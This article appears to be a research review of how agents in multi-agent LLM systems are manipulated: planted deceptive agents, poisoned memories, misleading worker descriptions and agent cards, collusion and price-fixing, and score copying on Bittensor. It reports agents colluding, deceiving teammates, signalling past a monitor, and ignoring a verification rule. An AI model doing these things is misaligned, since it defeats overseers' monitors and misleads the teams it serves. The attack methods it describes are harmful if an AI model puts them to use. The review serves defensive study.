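When researchers plant a saboteur, they know what it is trying to do because they wrote its instructions. Berdoz and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether a group could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 despite such saboteurs. Each honest agent starts with a random number, and no agent has a reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, all agents announce a number and a short explanation, then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is valid if the honest agents all hold the same number and one of them started with it.

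Even without saboteurs, only 41.6% of runs ended in a valid consensus. Many of the others ran out of time. The outcome depended on three conditions:

- **Model:** Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%.
- **Group size:** Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%.
- **Warnings:** Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs when its prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, and in 75.4% when it did not. Without the warning, agreement took half as long.

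The task is easy for ordinary software. If every agent adopted the lowest number announced in the first round, an honest group would agree immediately. The prompt without a warning also assured agents that everyone was honest, so the comparison is between a warning and a reassurance. A prompt that didn't mention whether agents were honest might give a result in between.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to groups of eight honest agents running on Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. The groups rarely settled on an invalid number. Most failed runs never reached a decision, so the Byzantine agents mainly damaged liveness, even when they made up less than a third of the group.

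The rules made this kind of sabotage easy. The saboteurs' instructions were to prevent agreement, and they won if time ran out. They could also keep voting to continue, in which case stopping required votes from six of the eight honest agents if there was one saboteur, seven if there were two, and all eight if there were three or four. The honest agents' instructions may have made matters worse. One line required all agents to propose the same number, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the stricter line would have waited for a saboteur that was never going to agree.

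The game also can't detect some kinds of steering. If a saboteur had talked the group into adopting a particular honest agent's number, the result would have counted as valid, so the low number of invalid results doesn't show that the group was hard to steer.

### When one agent changes the answer

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) found that a single planted agent did far more than delay a decision. The paper studied a design called Mixture of Agents, in which three agents respond to a question, three more read those responses and write their own, and a final model produces the answer. The questions were about long passages that the final model couldn't see. Honest agents knew the right answer and argued for it, while a deceptive agent argued for a wrong answer and against the right one.

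In the most severe case, each agent had only part of the passage. With Mixtral 8x22B as the final model, an honest team was right 92.8% of the time. One deceptive agent in the second layer cut this to 44.3%, not much better than the 37.9% that Mixtral achieved without help or access to the passage. When the researchers removed the deceptive agent's response, accuracy rose by 45 percentage points, even though the final model then lacked information from part of the passage.

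The effect was much smaller when every agent except the final model had the whole passage. With Llama 3.1 70B as the final model, one deceptive agent that argued for the wrong answer and attacked the right one reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. When the agent only argued for the wrong answer, accuracy was 96.4%. Smaller final models were easier to mislead. With Llama 3.1 8B, the agent that also attacked the right answer reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 71.8%.

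An attacker may not need to control a member of the team. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents M-Spoiler, a method for writing inputs designed to mislead one model the attacker knows well and make it stick to the wrong answer when a teammate disagrees. In the main tests, two agents debated whether a request was harmful, and the attack counted as a success only if both ended up calling a harmful request safe.

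The attack's success depended heavily on the targeted agent's teammate. When the attack targeted Qwen2 7B, it worked in 96.5% of cases with Llama 3 8B as the teammate, 57.6% with Llama 2 7B, and 7.6% with Vicuna 7B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. In larger groups, the majority decided after the debate, and the attack usually became less effective as the group grew. With 100 other agents, one misled agent has only one of 101 votes, so to change the result it has to persuade many others. But if the share of targeted agents stays the same as the group grows, the attack can become more effective.

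In other designs, one agent hears everyone's opinion and decides alone. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave such an agent the answers and reasons of five peers, and instructed some or all of the peers to defend a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two of these peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. When all five defended a wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

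The deciding models thus behaved roughly as if they were counting votes, although nothing required them to follow the majority. But the length and quality of the arguments also affected their decisions, so an agent that writes well can have more influence than a single vote would give it. A single misleading peer did more damage when it wrote a longer argument, and groups of misleading peers did more damage when they ran on more capable models.

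### Why some saboteurs block and others steer

The experiments differ in what the planted agents tried to do, what the others could check, and how the group reached a result.

| Experiment | Goal of the attack | What honest agents can check | How the group decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Prevent agreement | Nothing, since no number is better than another | Two-thirds of all agents must vote to stop, and all honest agents must hold the same number |
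| Wolf and colleagues | Promote a wrong answer | All or part of the passage, but the final model sees none of it | The final model writes an answer |
| Liu and colleagues | Promote a wrong answer | The request or question itself | Two agents must agree, or a majority decides |

The saboteurs in the number game had nothing to gain by steering the group towards a particular number. They also had little to argue with, because they could write a false explanation but no evidence favours 37 over 12. In the reading task, a deceptive agent could invent facts about the passage, and the final model had no way to check them. This helps explain why the attack became so much stronger when the passage was split, since other agents could no longer contradict every false claim from their own reading.

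The method of counting also affects the results. Wolf and colleagues' final model always had to give an answer, so a successful attack could produce a wrong answer but not a deadlock. In the number game, every honest agent had to end up with the same number, so an attacker could win by causing confusion. Liu and colleagues applied two definitions of success to the same pair of models. With Llama 2 as the teammate, the attack's success rate was 57.6% when both agents had to agree on the attacker's answer, and 95.1% when any departure from the correct answer was enough.

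When a team has a rule for deadlocks, an agent can also steer the outcome by blocking agreement. For example, if the team keeps its existing plan whenever a vote runs out of time, an agent that prefers that plan only has to prevent agreement.

### How a consistent minority wins

Even a vote with an honest majority can go wrong if the counting software doesn't recognise that two answers mean the same thing. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, demonstrated this with an agent that answers questions about a fictional company's policies from stored memories. An attacker has planted one of these memories. The system runs the agent five times, each time with a different random selection of memories, and chooses the most common response. The votes come from repeated runs of one agent, but the same problem can arise when separate agents vote.

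Responses from runs that include the planted memory tend to repeat the same specific claim, such as a spending limit of $50,000. Responses from the other runs are often differently worded versions of "I don't know." Suppose two responses give the false limit and three are versions of "I don't know." If the software counts only identical text as the same vote, the false limit wins because it gets two votes and each of the other responses gets one. If another language model first groups the responses by meaning, "I don't know" wins three to two.

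Sharma applied both methods to the same responses in 15 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 93.3% of them when the software counted strings and 13.3% when it counted verdicts. The second figure was unusually low, since the attack succeeded in 37.8% of 450 trials with verdicts. Sharma didn't repeat the string count on that scale, but if its rate stayed near 93%, counting verdicts would reduce successful attacks by a factor of about 2.5, rather than the factor of 7 in the 15 scenarios.

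The test's design explains why so many attacks still succeeded. Each run used 5 of 11 memories, so it had a 45% chance of including the planted one. The planted memory would reach at least three of the five runs in 41.5% of trials, and the false claim could then win a true majority. It would reach at least two runs in 75% of trials, which is enough to win a count of identical responses if the false ones match and all the others differ. Sharma's proof suggests that even one false response would usually win, but a single response would only tie with the rest.

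When honest voters word the same response differently, they divide their own support, whereas a manipulator who adds a near-copy of a rival plan divides that plan's supporters. In a team of five, two colluding agents that agree on exact wording could beat three honest ones that each word their response differently. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because every voter picks from the same fixed list.

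Counting verdicts requires a judge that can sort the responses reliably. Sharma's judge labelled each response as correct, malicious or neither, but a judge that could identify malicious responses could reject them without a vote. In practice, a team would more likely use a judge that groups responses by meaning, with no information about which are true, and an attacker could try to mislead it. Even an accurate count may leave the team without an answer, as when "don't know" beats the false spending limit by three votes to two.

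## Experiments with false self-descriptions and collusion

An agent can also steer a team through a false self-description rather than a false bid. In many teams, a language model acts as the planner and assigns tasks based on a short description of each worker. The workers' developers write these descriptions, and the planner usually acts on them without checking. Several agents can also steer a team by colluding.

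### Descriptions that mislead a planner

In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a team of one planner and seven workers, including one that searches the web, one that runs commands on a computer and one that manages a database. The team worked on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require several steps and several kinds of file. The researchers added text to the database worker's description to influence the planner and left everything else unchanged, including the worker's behavior.

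| Aim of the added text | Plans that used the targeted worker, before | After | Tasks solved (84.3% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send more work to the command-line worker | 1.9% | 13.2% | 72.5% |
| Keep work away from the web worker | 60.4% | 3.8% | 37.3% |

Driving work away from a useful worker did far more damage. In one example, the planner asked a general reasoning worker to supply facts that the web worker would have looked up. The team also used 87% fewer tokens, so a report on token use alone would have shown an improvement.

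The evidence on attracting work is weaker. The percentages fit a test of about 50 tasks, which would mean that the command-line worker went from one plan to seven and the team solved six fewer tasks. Chance could account for part of that drop. But more than half of the subtasks the command-line worker received didn't match its stated abilities, so the planner was clearly choosing badly.

In both tests, the altered description belonged to a worker that neither gained nor lost the work being assigned, and the planner only had to read it. A developer with two agents on a marketplace could therefore use one to promote the other or to discredit a competitor. The added text didn't have to say anything false about the database worker, so testing that worker's abilities would not have exposed the problem. The experiment didn't cover the simpler case of a worker that praises itself, but Yu and colleagues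 cite earlier attacks in which a tool's own description got it selected.

With each of six models as the planner, the web worker almost disappeared from the plans. In a second agent system, OWL, its share fell from 63% to 24%, and the success rate fell from 69% to 46%.

Yu and colleagues also built a filter, DescGuard, that rewrites a description before it reaches the planner and keeps only statements about the worker itself. With the filter, the web worker again appeared in 56.6% of plans, and the team again solved 84.3% of tasks. However, DescGuard doesn't check whether a worker can do what it advertises, so a specific false claim of skill could get through.

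In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that subagents can win work outside their assigned scope while most tasks still succeed, so a team can't rely on a drop in success to detect the problem.

### Measuring collusion by its results

Collusion can pay even under a strategy-proof rule such as VCG, because a losing agent can raise its partner's payment. To find out whether language models collude, researchers can study what agents say or what they do. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, do both, in teams whose members are supposed to share one goal. They use three simulated workplaces:

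- In Hospital, departments schedule patients while another agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies.
- In Jira, agents acting for software engineers each claim one ticket, meaning one piece of work on a project.
- In Meeting, assistants arrange meetings around people's calendars.

Software scores every outcome, so the researchers can calculate the team's regret, which is the value of the best possible joint outcome minus the value of the actual one. Suppose three agents each take one of four tickets, with a heavy penalty if two agents take the same one. The table shows what each ticket is worth if a given agent does it.

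| Agent | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The best assignment gives ticket 2 to A, ticket 3 to B and ticket 1 to C, for a total of 25. Suppose A and B privately agree that A will take ticket 1 and B will take ticket 3, and they persuade C to take ticket 2. The total is then 9 + 7 + 3 = 19, so the team's regret is 6.

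Because team regret doesn't show who gained, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. A and B have a regret of 0, while C has a regret of 3 because it could have earned 6 instead of 3 by taking ticket 4. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the colluders', or 3 − 0 = 3 here.

This measure doesn't detect every misallocation. If C had noticed and taken ticket 4, C's regret and the coalition advantage would both be zero, but A would still have the ticket that C could do best, and team regret would still be 3.

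The researchers also have a language model read the agents' messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. This judge can miss agents that coordinate without saying so, and it can give a high score to a plan that the agents never carry out. Regret can result from incompetence as well as collusion, so the researchers compare teams with and without a private channel on the same problems. They also know every agent's rewards and which agents might be colluding, while the operator of a real team often knows neither.

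### Talk that changes nothing

In the main experiment, two members of each team had a private channel but no instruction to collude. Across 19 models, the judge's score clearly rose, by an average of 0.51 points. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have helped the pair.

Nakamura and colleagues nevertheless write that most models show a propensity to collude. Judged by their actions, 11 of the 19 models showed some rise in coalition advantage, but about half would be expected to even if the channel had no effect. The researchers ran a larger test with GPT-4.1-mini, which they picked because it had already shown a large rise. They found a rise of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30, and call the result exploratory.

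Some of the private talk was innocent. In the paper's example from this condition, an agent tells its partner which task it wants and suggests that they avoid duplicating work.

When the prompt told the pair to maximize its combined reward, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least a point in 15. Even so, colluders often planned more than they achieved. A pair running on Kimi K2 gained little even when it chose its tasks before everyone else, so the reason was not that others had already taken the good tasks. Telling the pair to deceive its teammates helped it less than just telling it to maximize its reward. The paper concludes that persuasion generally makes collusion more effective, but its detailed results don't support this. Colluders with a persuasion tactic had lower average regret than colluders without one in only 13 of 27 comparisons,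 each based on five runs.

In Meeting, several agents repeated the false claim that a teammate was away all week. The more agents repeated it, the more their teammates believed it, but the quality of the schedules changed less than their beliefs did.

The outcome depended more on what the colluders controlled. In Hospital, coalitions that included the provisioner usually achieved their goals, while coalitions of departments often failed to. When told to benefit themselves discreetly, coalitions with the provisioner usually did better than the other agents while the hospital's overall regret stayed at the level of an honest team. An operator who watched only the team's total score would therefore not have detected the collusion.

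### Price-fixing in double auctions

Researchers more often study collusion in markets. In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks, the lowest prices they will accept. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo et al., 2025) simulated a double auction with five buyers and five sellers of metal. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, and the price of each trade was the midpoint between the matched bid and ask. Each agent was instructed to maximize its company's profit.

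The researchers varied whether sellers could message each other. In some sessions, a message from the seller's chief executive threatened to shut the agent down if it didn't maintain healthy margins. In others, sellers knew that an overseer was reading their messages for signs of collusion. If the overseer found strong evidence, it limited all further messages to five characters. These are the results for sellers running on GPT-4.1:

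| Condition | Average price | Total profit of all sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could talk showed more intent to coordinate in their private reasoning, and their asking prices became higher and more alike. The overseer brought prices down, although some sellers kept trying to signal to each other within the five-character limit. Pressure from the chief executive almost completely cancelled the overseer's effect on prices.

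Results also varied by model in a separate set of sessions. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more and charged an average of $91.44, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were more willing to compromise with buyers and charged $88.63. Mixed groups charged $89.37 and made the highest profit, $638.

Colluding sellers often earned less because they sold less. Dividing each profit by the average margin over the $80 cost gives an estimate of about 80 trades per session without messages, 43 with messages and 23 under pressure, out of a possible 150. The chief executive also said in the message that management was tracking the average price of completed trades, so a seller that held out for a high price and sold almost nothing was doing roughly what the chief executive asked.

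The size of the loss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for profit was $385 to $919 without messages and $381 to $521 with them. GPT-4.1 sellers with messages earned $603 in the separate sessions that compared models, where the buyers were a mixture of GPT-4.1 and Claude. It is safer to conclude only that collusion didn't reliably increase profit.

High prices are also weak evidence of collusion in this market. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but there are as many buyers as sellers, and each can trade one lot per round. Every seller could find a buyer at any price between $80 and $100, so none has to undercut the others. If everyone had traded in every round at $90, the sellers would have made $1,500, more than twice what any group earned. Poor trading may explain some of the results. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that prices in double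 auctions come less close to the competitive price when the traders are language models than when they are people.

Agents often propose fixing prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat, in which the prompts told agents to maximize profit but didn't mention coordination. Another model read the logs and scored each game's illegality out of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% with Grok 3 Beta to 75% with Grok 4. The study didn't compare profits with and without the chat, so these scores don't show that the price-fixing worked. The judging model also gave high scores when sellers had agreed on a price with a buyer, which is ordinary bargaining in many markets.

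### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Agents that a reward has taught to collude may keep colluding after the reward is removed. Cahyono (2026) first tried to test this in a double auction and a pricing game in *Sticky Collusion*. Neither gave a usable result, because new agents didn't compete in the first place and so had no honest behavior to return to.

Cahyono therefore used pairs of agents that check pieces of code and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent is allowed to accept only after reading its partner's complete log. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but messages can't exceed 200, so an agent that follows this rule must always reject. Each correct verdict on the partner's work earns 10 points, and accepting is usually correct. A round counts as collusive if both agents accept.

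Many pairs learned to collude when they received rewards, but none did without a reward. Cahyono saved the histories of 15 colluding pairs for each of three models and resumed them, changing one thing at a time. The table shows the share of later rounds that were collusive.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
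| Reward stops, with a notice to the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each violation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents' records of earlier rounds kept the collusion going. Deleting only part of these records, such as the chat or the agents' private notes, ended the collusion in one of nine combinations of model and deleted part.

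Replacing one agent ended the collusion if the reward had stopped, because the newcomer followed the rule. But the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept unchecked work too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs all began colluding within five rounds anyway. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

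Making the rule possible to follow worked best. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty code, the agents that had colluded read the full logs and accepted only 2 of the 135 faulty pieces.

It is debatable whether these pairs were colluding. Some had explicitly agreed to ignore the rule, but many agents relaxed it on their own and kept doing so even when their partner refused, which looks more like habit than conspiracy. The pairs' verdicts were also usually correct, so a regret measure based on accuracy might have shown no loss. The rates may also be higher than in a typical team, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had begun to collude within ten rounds.

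### From markets to teams with one goal

A team that pays its members for each task runs an internal market where the members are the sellers and the team is the only buyer. Members that can talk privately have the same reason as the metal sellers to keep prices high. They might do better than those sellers, because buyers in Agrawal and colleagues' auction could refuse a high price and wait, while a team with a deadline may have to pay.

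Instructions affected the results in both settings. Pressure to protect margins raised prices in the auction, and in Colosseum, a prompt to favor two members increased their advantage with most models. Agents in both settings talked about colluding more than they profited from it.

If a team makes no payments, however, its members have no price to fix, and they have no reason to collude unless some of them have another goal. The rules of market experiments set sellers against buyers, so these experiments can't show how often collusion would arise in such a team.

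The harm is also different, because price fixing moves value from buyers to sellers. A batch of metal creates the same $20 of value whether it sells for $90 or $96, and the higher price only gives the seller more of it. The market as a whole loses value only when a trade doesn't happen. Successful price fixing inside a paid team could likewise leave the quality of the work unchanged, so it wouldn't show up in a regret measure unless the team counted its payments as a cost.

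Teammates are supposed to divide up tasks, whereas rival sellers that divide up customers are colluding. Nakamura and colleagues tested a monitor that read the private messages of pairs prompted to collude and reported any private agreement about who would take which task. It cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. In an ordinary team, the same monitor would also report teammates that agreed on tasks only to avoid duplicating work.

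## What has been observed in systems in use

Evidence of manipulation outside experiments is scarce, mainly because few working teams hold auctions or votes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent suppliers for the Australian government. They found, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, that organisations rarely design agents to coordinate with one another. The main exception is coding, where one agent splits up a job and delegates the parts to worker agents. Some customer-facing systems also use a router to send each query to a specialist agent. In both cases a central agent decides who does the work, so there are no bids to falsify. Companies that do run internal auctions or votes seldom publish them.

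Agents can also form teams that nobody designed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated on a message board nobody had approved. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts their number at about 1,200.

Public records can show that participants use a particular trick, and sometimes that they benefit from it. The records rarely reveal intent, because they contain what a participant submitted, not what it believed. They are also poor evidence of how common manipulation is, because a successful lie looks like an honest report and the few systems with public records may not resemble private ones.

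### What public agent cards claim

Many agent cards are public because agents use them to find one another. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a search of 36.1 million internet domains that found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. The search would have missed cards in private registries, but it suggests that few agents advertise openly so far.

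An agent's card gives its name, a description and a list of skills, all in free text that another agent's language model reads before choosing which agent to use. Software can check that the required fields are present, and an optional digital signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. Neither check shows whether the agent has the skills listed.

Two people read all 310 cards and looked for ten kinds of manipulation, including unsupported performance figures, skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose, disguised characters and instructions aimed at the model reading the card. They judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. At first they disagreed on ten cards, each time about whether the card was benign or suspicious.

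One card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein. Its description claimed "94.7% accuracy" and said that for certain kinds of tool, "Einstein should be the top recommendation". The deceptive résumés that Yu and colleagues tested worked similarly, by putting advice to the planner in a worker's description. The writer may have wanted to steer other people's agents, or may just have written the kind of copy companies write for search engines. The survey also doesn't show whether any agent followed the advice.

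About 9% of the cards had a visible problem, but this isn't the share of agents that make false claims, because the two readers judged only the text and didn't run the agents. The readers would have counted a card as benign if it listed, without boasting, a skill the agent lacks, and false claims of that kind drive Mittal's market for lemons. Some of the suspicious cards may also contain boasts that are true.

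### Screening the cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also built a screening tool, SECCARD. It first checks the card's required fields. Fixed rules then add points for warning signs such as superlatives, invisible characters and odd web addresses. Finally, a separate language model with no tools or memory reads the card and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. The researchers tried nine models as the judge and measured their performance separately from the fixed rules.

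The judges were tested on the 310 natural cards and on planted attacks. The attacks were planted in ten copies of each of 60 benign cards, one copy for each kind of manipulation. The table gives the results for four of the judges.

| Judge | Natural defects found (28 cards) | False alarms on natural benign cards (282) | Planted attacks found (600 cards) | False alarms on the unaltered originals (60) |
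|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.5 found 97.0% of the planted attacks and raised one false alarm on the 60 originals. Among the natural cards, it flagged 25 of the 28 with defects and 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings on these cards were false.

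The planted attacks were probably easier to spot because they followed the list of ten manipulations the researchers had designed the tool around, while many natural defects were mild enough for human readers to disagree about them.

The low rate of false alarms in the planted test is also doubtful. The researchers drew the 60 originals at random from the 282 benign cards, so a judge should flag about the same share of both, but all nine judges flagged a smaller share of the 60. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 5.0% of the 60 and 25.9% of the 282. That gap is too large to be chance, so either the sample was unusually easy or the two tests differed in some other way. A team that used GPT-5.5 to screen real cards should expect false alarms on about 5% of benign ones.

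Neither test shows how well the tool would catch real attackers. The readers called only one of the natural cards malicious, and the researchers wrote the planted attacks themselves. The researchers also measured only detection, so a card that the tool missed might still have failed to mislead a planner.

### Voting with money on Bittensor

Bittensor, a network that pays for AI services in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, has a much longer record of actual votes. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026. Each is a market for one kind of service, such as text generation or protein folding, with up to 256 participants. Participants called miners do the work, and others called validators test and score it. A subnet's miners together receive 41% of the new TAO it earns, its validators receive another 41%, and its owner gets the remaining 18%.

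A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the amount of TAO that it and its backers have locked up. Splitting a stake among several false names therefore adds no voting power, though false names can be profitable in an auction. The participants are programs run by people and companies, so a dishonest score more likely reflects an owner's strategy than a language model's.

Validators could inflate the scores of miners they own. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the rule against this. For each miner, the network finds

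the highest score w such that validators with at least a share κ of the stake gave the miner w or more

and cuts every higher score back to w. The share κ is normally one half. Suppose three validators each divide 100 points between miners M and N, and the owner of validator C also owns M.

| Validator | Share of stake | Points for M | Points for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10 | 90 |
| B | 25% | 20 | 80 |
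| C | 35% | 90 | 10 |
| Limit | | 20 | 80 |

Only C gave M more than 20 points, and C has 35% of the stake. B and C together have 60%, and both gave M at least 20, so the limit for M is 20. The limit for N is 80, which reduces A's score for N to 80. Weighted by stake, M's total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.35 × 20 = 16, and N's is 55.5. M gets 22.4% of the miners' reward, compared with 40.5% without the limits.

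C also loses as a validator. If the network applies its full penalty, a validator's reward in a single round depends on its stake and on how many of its points it keeps. C keeps only 30 of its 100 points, so it gets 14.7% of the validators' reward despite holding 35% of the stake. Together, C and M receive 18.5% of the two rewards, compared with 23.1% if C had scored honestly, say 10 and 90 like A.

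A smaller lie does benefit the pair, however. If C gives M 20 points and N 80, all its points count and the pair receives 26.6%. Like a trimmed average, the rule stops extreme reports but still allows dishonest ones that fall within the range of honest opinion.

Dishonest participants can manipulate scores more easily when honest validators disagree. To keep their share of the network in Bittensor's simulations, honest participants with 60% of the stake needed their miners to supply 60% of the useful work when scores didn't vary, and 73% when scores varied by 40% of their average. These guarantees also assume that honest participants hold most of the stake. According to Bittensor, lowering κ would let smaller coalitions set the limit.

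### Copied scores

The rule pays validators for agreeing with one another, so they could earn more cheaply by copying public scores than by testing miners. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators waited for others to publish, calculated the scores that the network was most likely to accept, and submitted those.

In the example, honest validator A keeps only 90 of its 100 points because its score for N was above the limit. A copier that submits 20 and 80 keeps all 100 without testing anyone. Bittensor acknowledges that such copiers earned more per TAO staked than any single honest validator. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that new validators had a further motive to copy, because they need good returns to attract backers and backers to get a large stake.

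A copied score can be accurate, but it adds no information. Copied votes also share their errors, which violates the jury theorem's assumption that voters err independently. If most validators copy, the few that still test miners decide the result, bad miners stay longer, and good new miners wait longer for recognition.

Bittensor responded with a method it calls commit-reveal. Validators submit sealed scores, which the network publishes only after a delay, so anyone copying them has to use old scores. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates the third version, which encrypts the scores, to December 2024.

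Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the organisation behind the network, had estimated how much a delay would help. The researchers replayed real scores and stakes from 30 subnets and added an artificial copier with 5% of the stake. With delays of up to about 23 hours, the copier's return per TAO fell below the median validator's in 20 subnets, but no delay they tried achieved this in the other 10.

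The copier's return did not fall below 82% of the median in any subnet. Below that level, a copier would earn more by backing another validator, which by default keeps 18% of its backers' earnings. Opentensor therefore expected copiers to remain. The comparison leaves out the cost of testing, which only honest validators pay.

Delaying the release of scores discourages copying only if the miners' performance changes in the meantime. If the same miners stay best for weeks, the old scores remain accurate and copying them is still profitable. A longer delay also slows the discovery of good new miners and increases their risk of removal.

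In August 2025, TrustedStake, a company that manages customers' stakes, said the difference in returns between copiers and other validators had become negligible (TAO Daily, *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*). The company credited both its own system and the network's changes, so its statement is weak evidence that commit-reveal worked.

Copiers are hard to identify even with complete records. Opentensor gives the example of two validators whose scores rise and fall in the same pattern. The second seems to copy the first after a short delay, but the first also seems to copy the second's much earlier scores. An honest validator with a slow connection could look like a copier too, and two validators that test the same miners well should agree anyway. Records can show that copying was profitable and that some scores were suspiciously alike, but similar scores alone don't prove that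 a particular validator skipped its tests.

### Who holds the votes

The limit on scores protects a subnet only while no dishonest group holds most of its stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets, or accounts, held 90% of the stake. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together form a 51% majority of the stake. In a subnet with 256 participants, 1% would be two or three wallets.

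Most of these wallets belonged to miners, which don't vote, so the figures partly reflect which wallets need a stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet. One person may control several wallets, which would make power more concentrated than it looks. A validator's stake may also belong to many backers, who can move it elsewhere. The figures show that a few wallets could have set the scores in many subnets, but not that their owners did so.

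Lui and Sun also conclude that Bittensor rewards stake more than quality. Among miners, the correlation between stake and reward was roughly 0.5 to 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between performance and reward. But they measure performance by what Bittensor calls trust, the share of a miner's score that remains after the limit is applied. A miner can have perfect trust even if every validator agrees that it is poor, so the weak correlation doesn't show that good work goes unrewarded.

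One proposal aims to spread power more widely by ignoring any part of a wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. In calculations that assume owners keep their wallets as they are, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from between 1 and 2% to about 20%. But a large holder could get around the cap by dividing its stake among several wallets, so the proposal would bring back the advantage of using false names, which voting by stake removes.

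All these figures predate an upgrade on 13 February 2025 that changed how the network values its subnets. Lui and Sun excluded later data so that all their records came from the same version of the protocol. They expected the upgrade to affect how concentrated power is, but left that question to future research.

### Peer ranking on Fortytwo

Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network in which the voters also do the work. Each participant, or node, runs a model that answers the user's question and then compares random pairs of the other nodes' answers. The network converts these comparisons into a ranking by giving each answer a quality score π, chosen so that the probability of answer i beating answer j is

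πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If one answer has a score of 3 and another has 1, the first should win 75% of their comparisons.

On GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions that Tian and colleagues also used, this method got 85.9% right, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among the same models. Requiring nodes to write a short reason for each choice improved accuracy by 5.3%. When the researchers added distracting or misleading text to the prompts, accuracy fell by 0.12%, compared with 6.2% for a single model. These results come from benchmarks rather than customers' requests, and the test with misleading text did not cover nodes that vote dishonestly.

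To guard against dishonest nodes, the design also bars nodes from ranking their own answers, which would prevent the self-voting that Tian and colleagues saw in GPT-5. A node must also pass tests in its claimed fields before it can join paid work, and Larin and colleagues argue that the computing these tests require discourages operators from creating false identities. But an operator with a good model could still get several nodes through the tests and have them favour one another's answers. Larin and colleagues propose looking for such patterns.

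Nodes with a better reputation would have more influence on the ranking. A node's reputation depends partly on how often its own answers win and partly on how often its comparisons match the final ranking. The second part creates the same incentive as Bittensor's rule, because a node can gain influence by predicting what the other nodes will prefer, even when it thinks they are wrong.

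## Tests of safeguards

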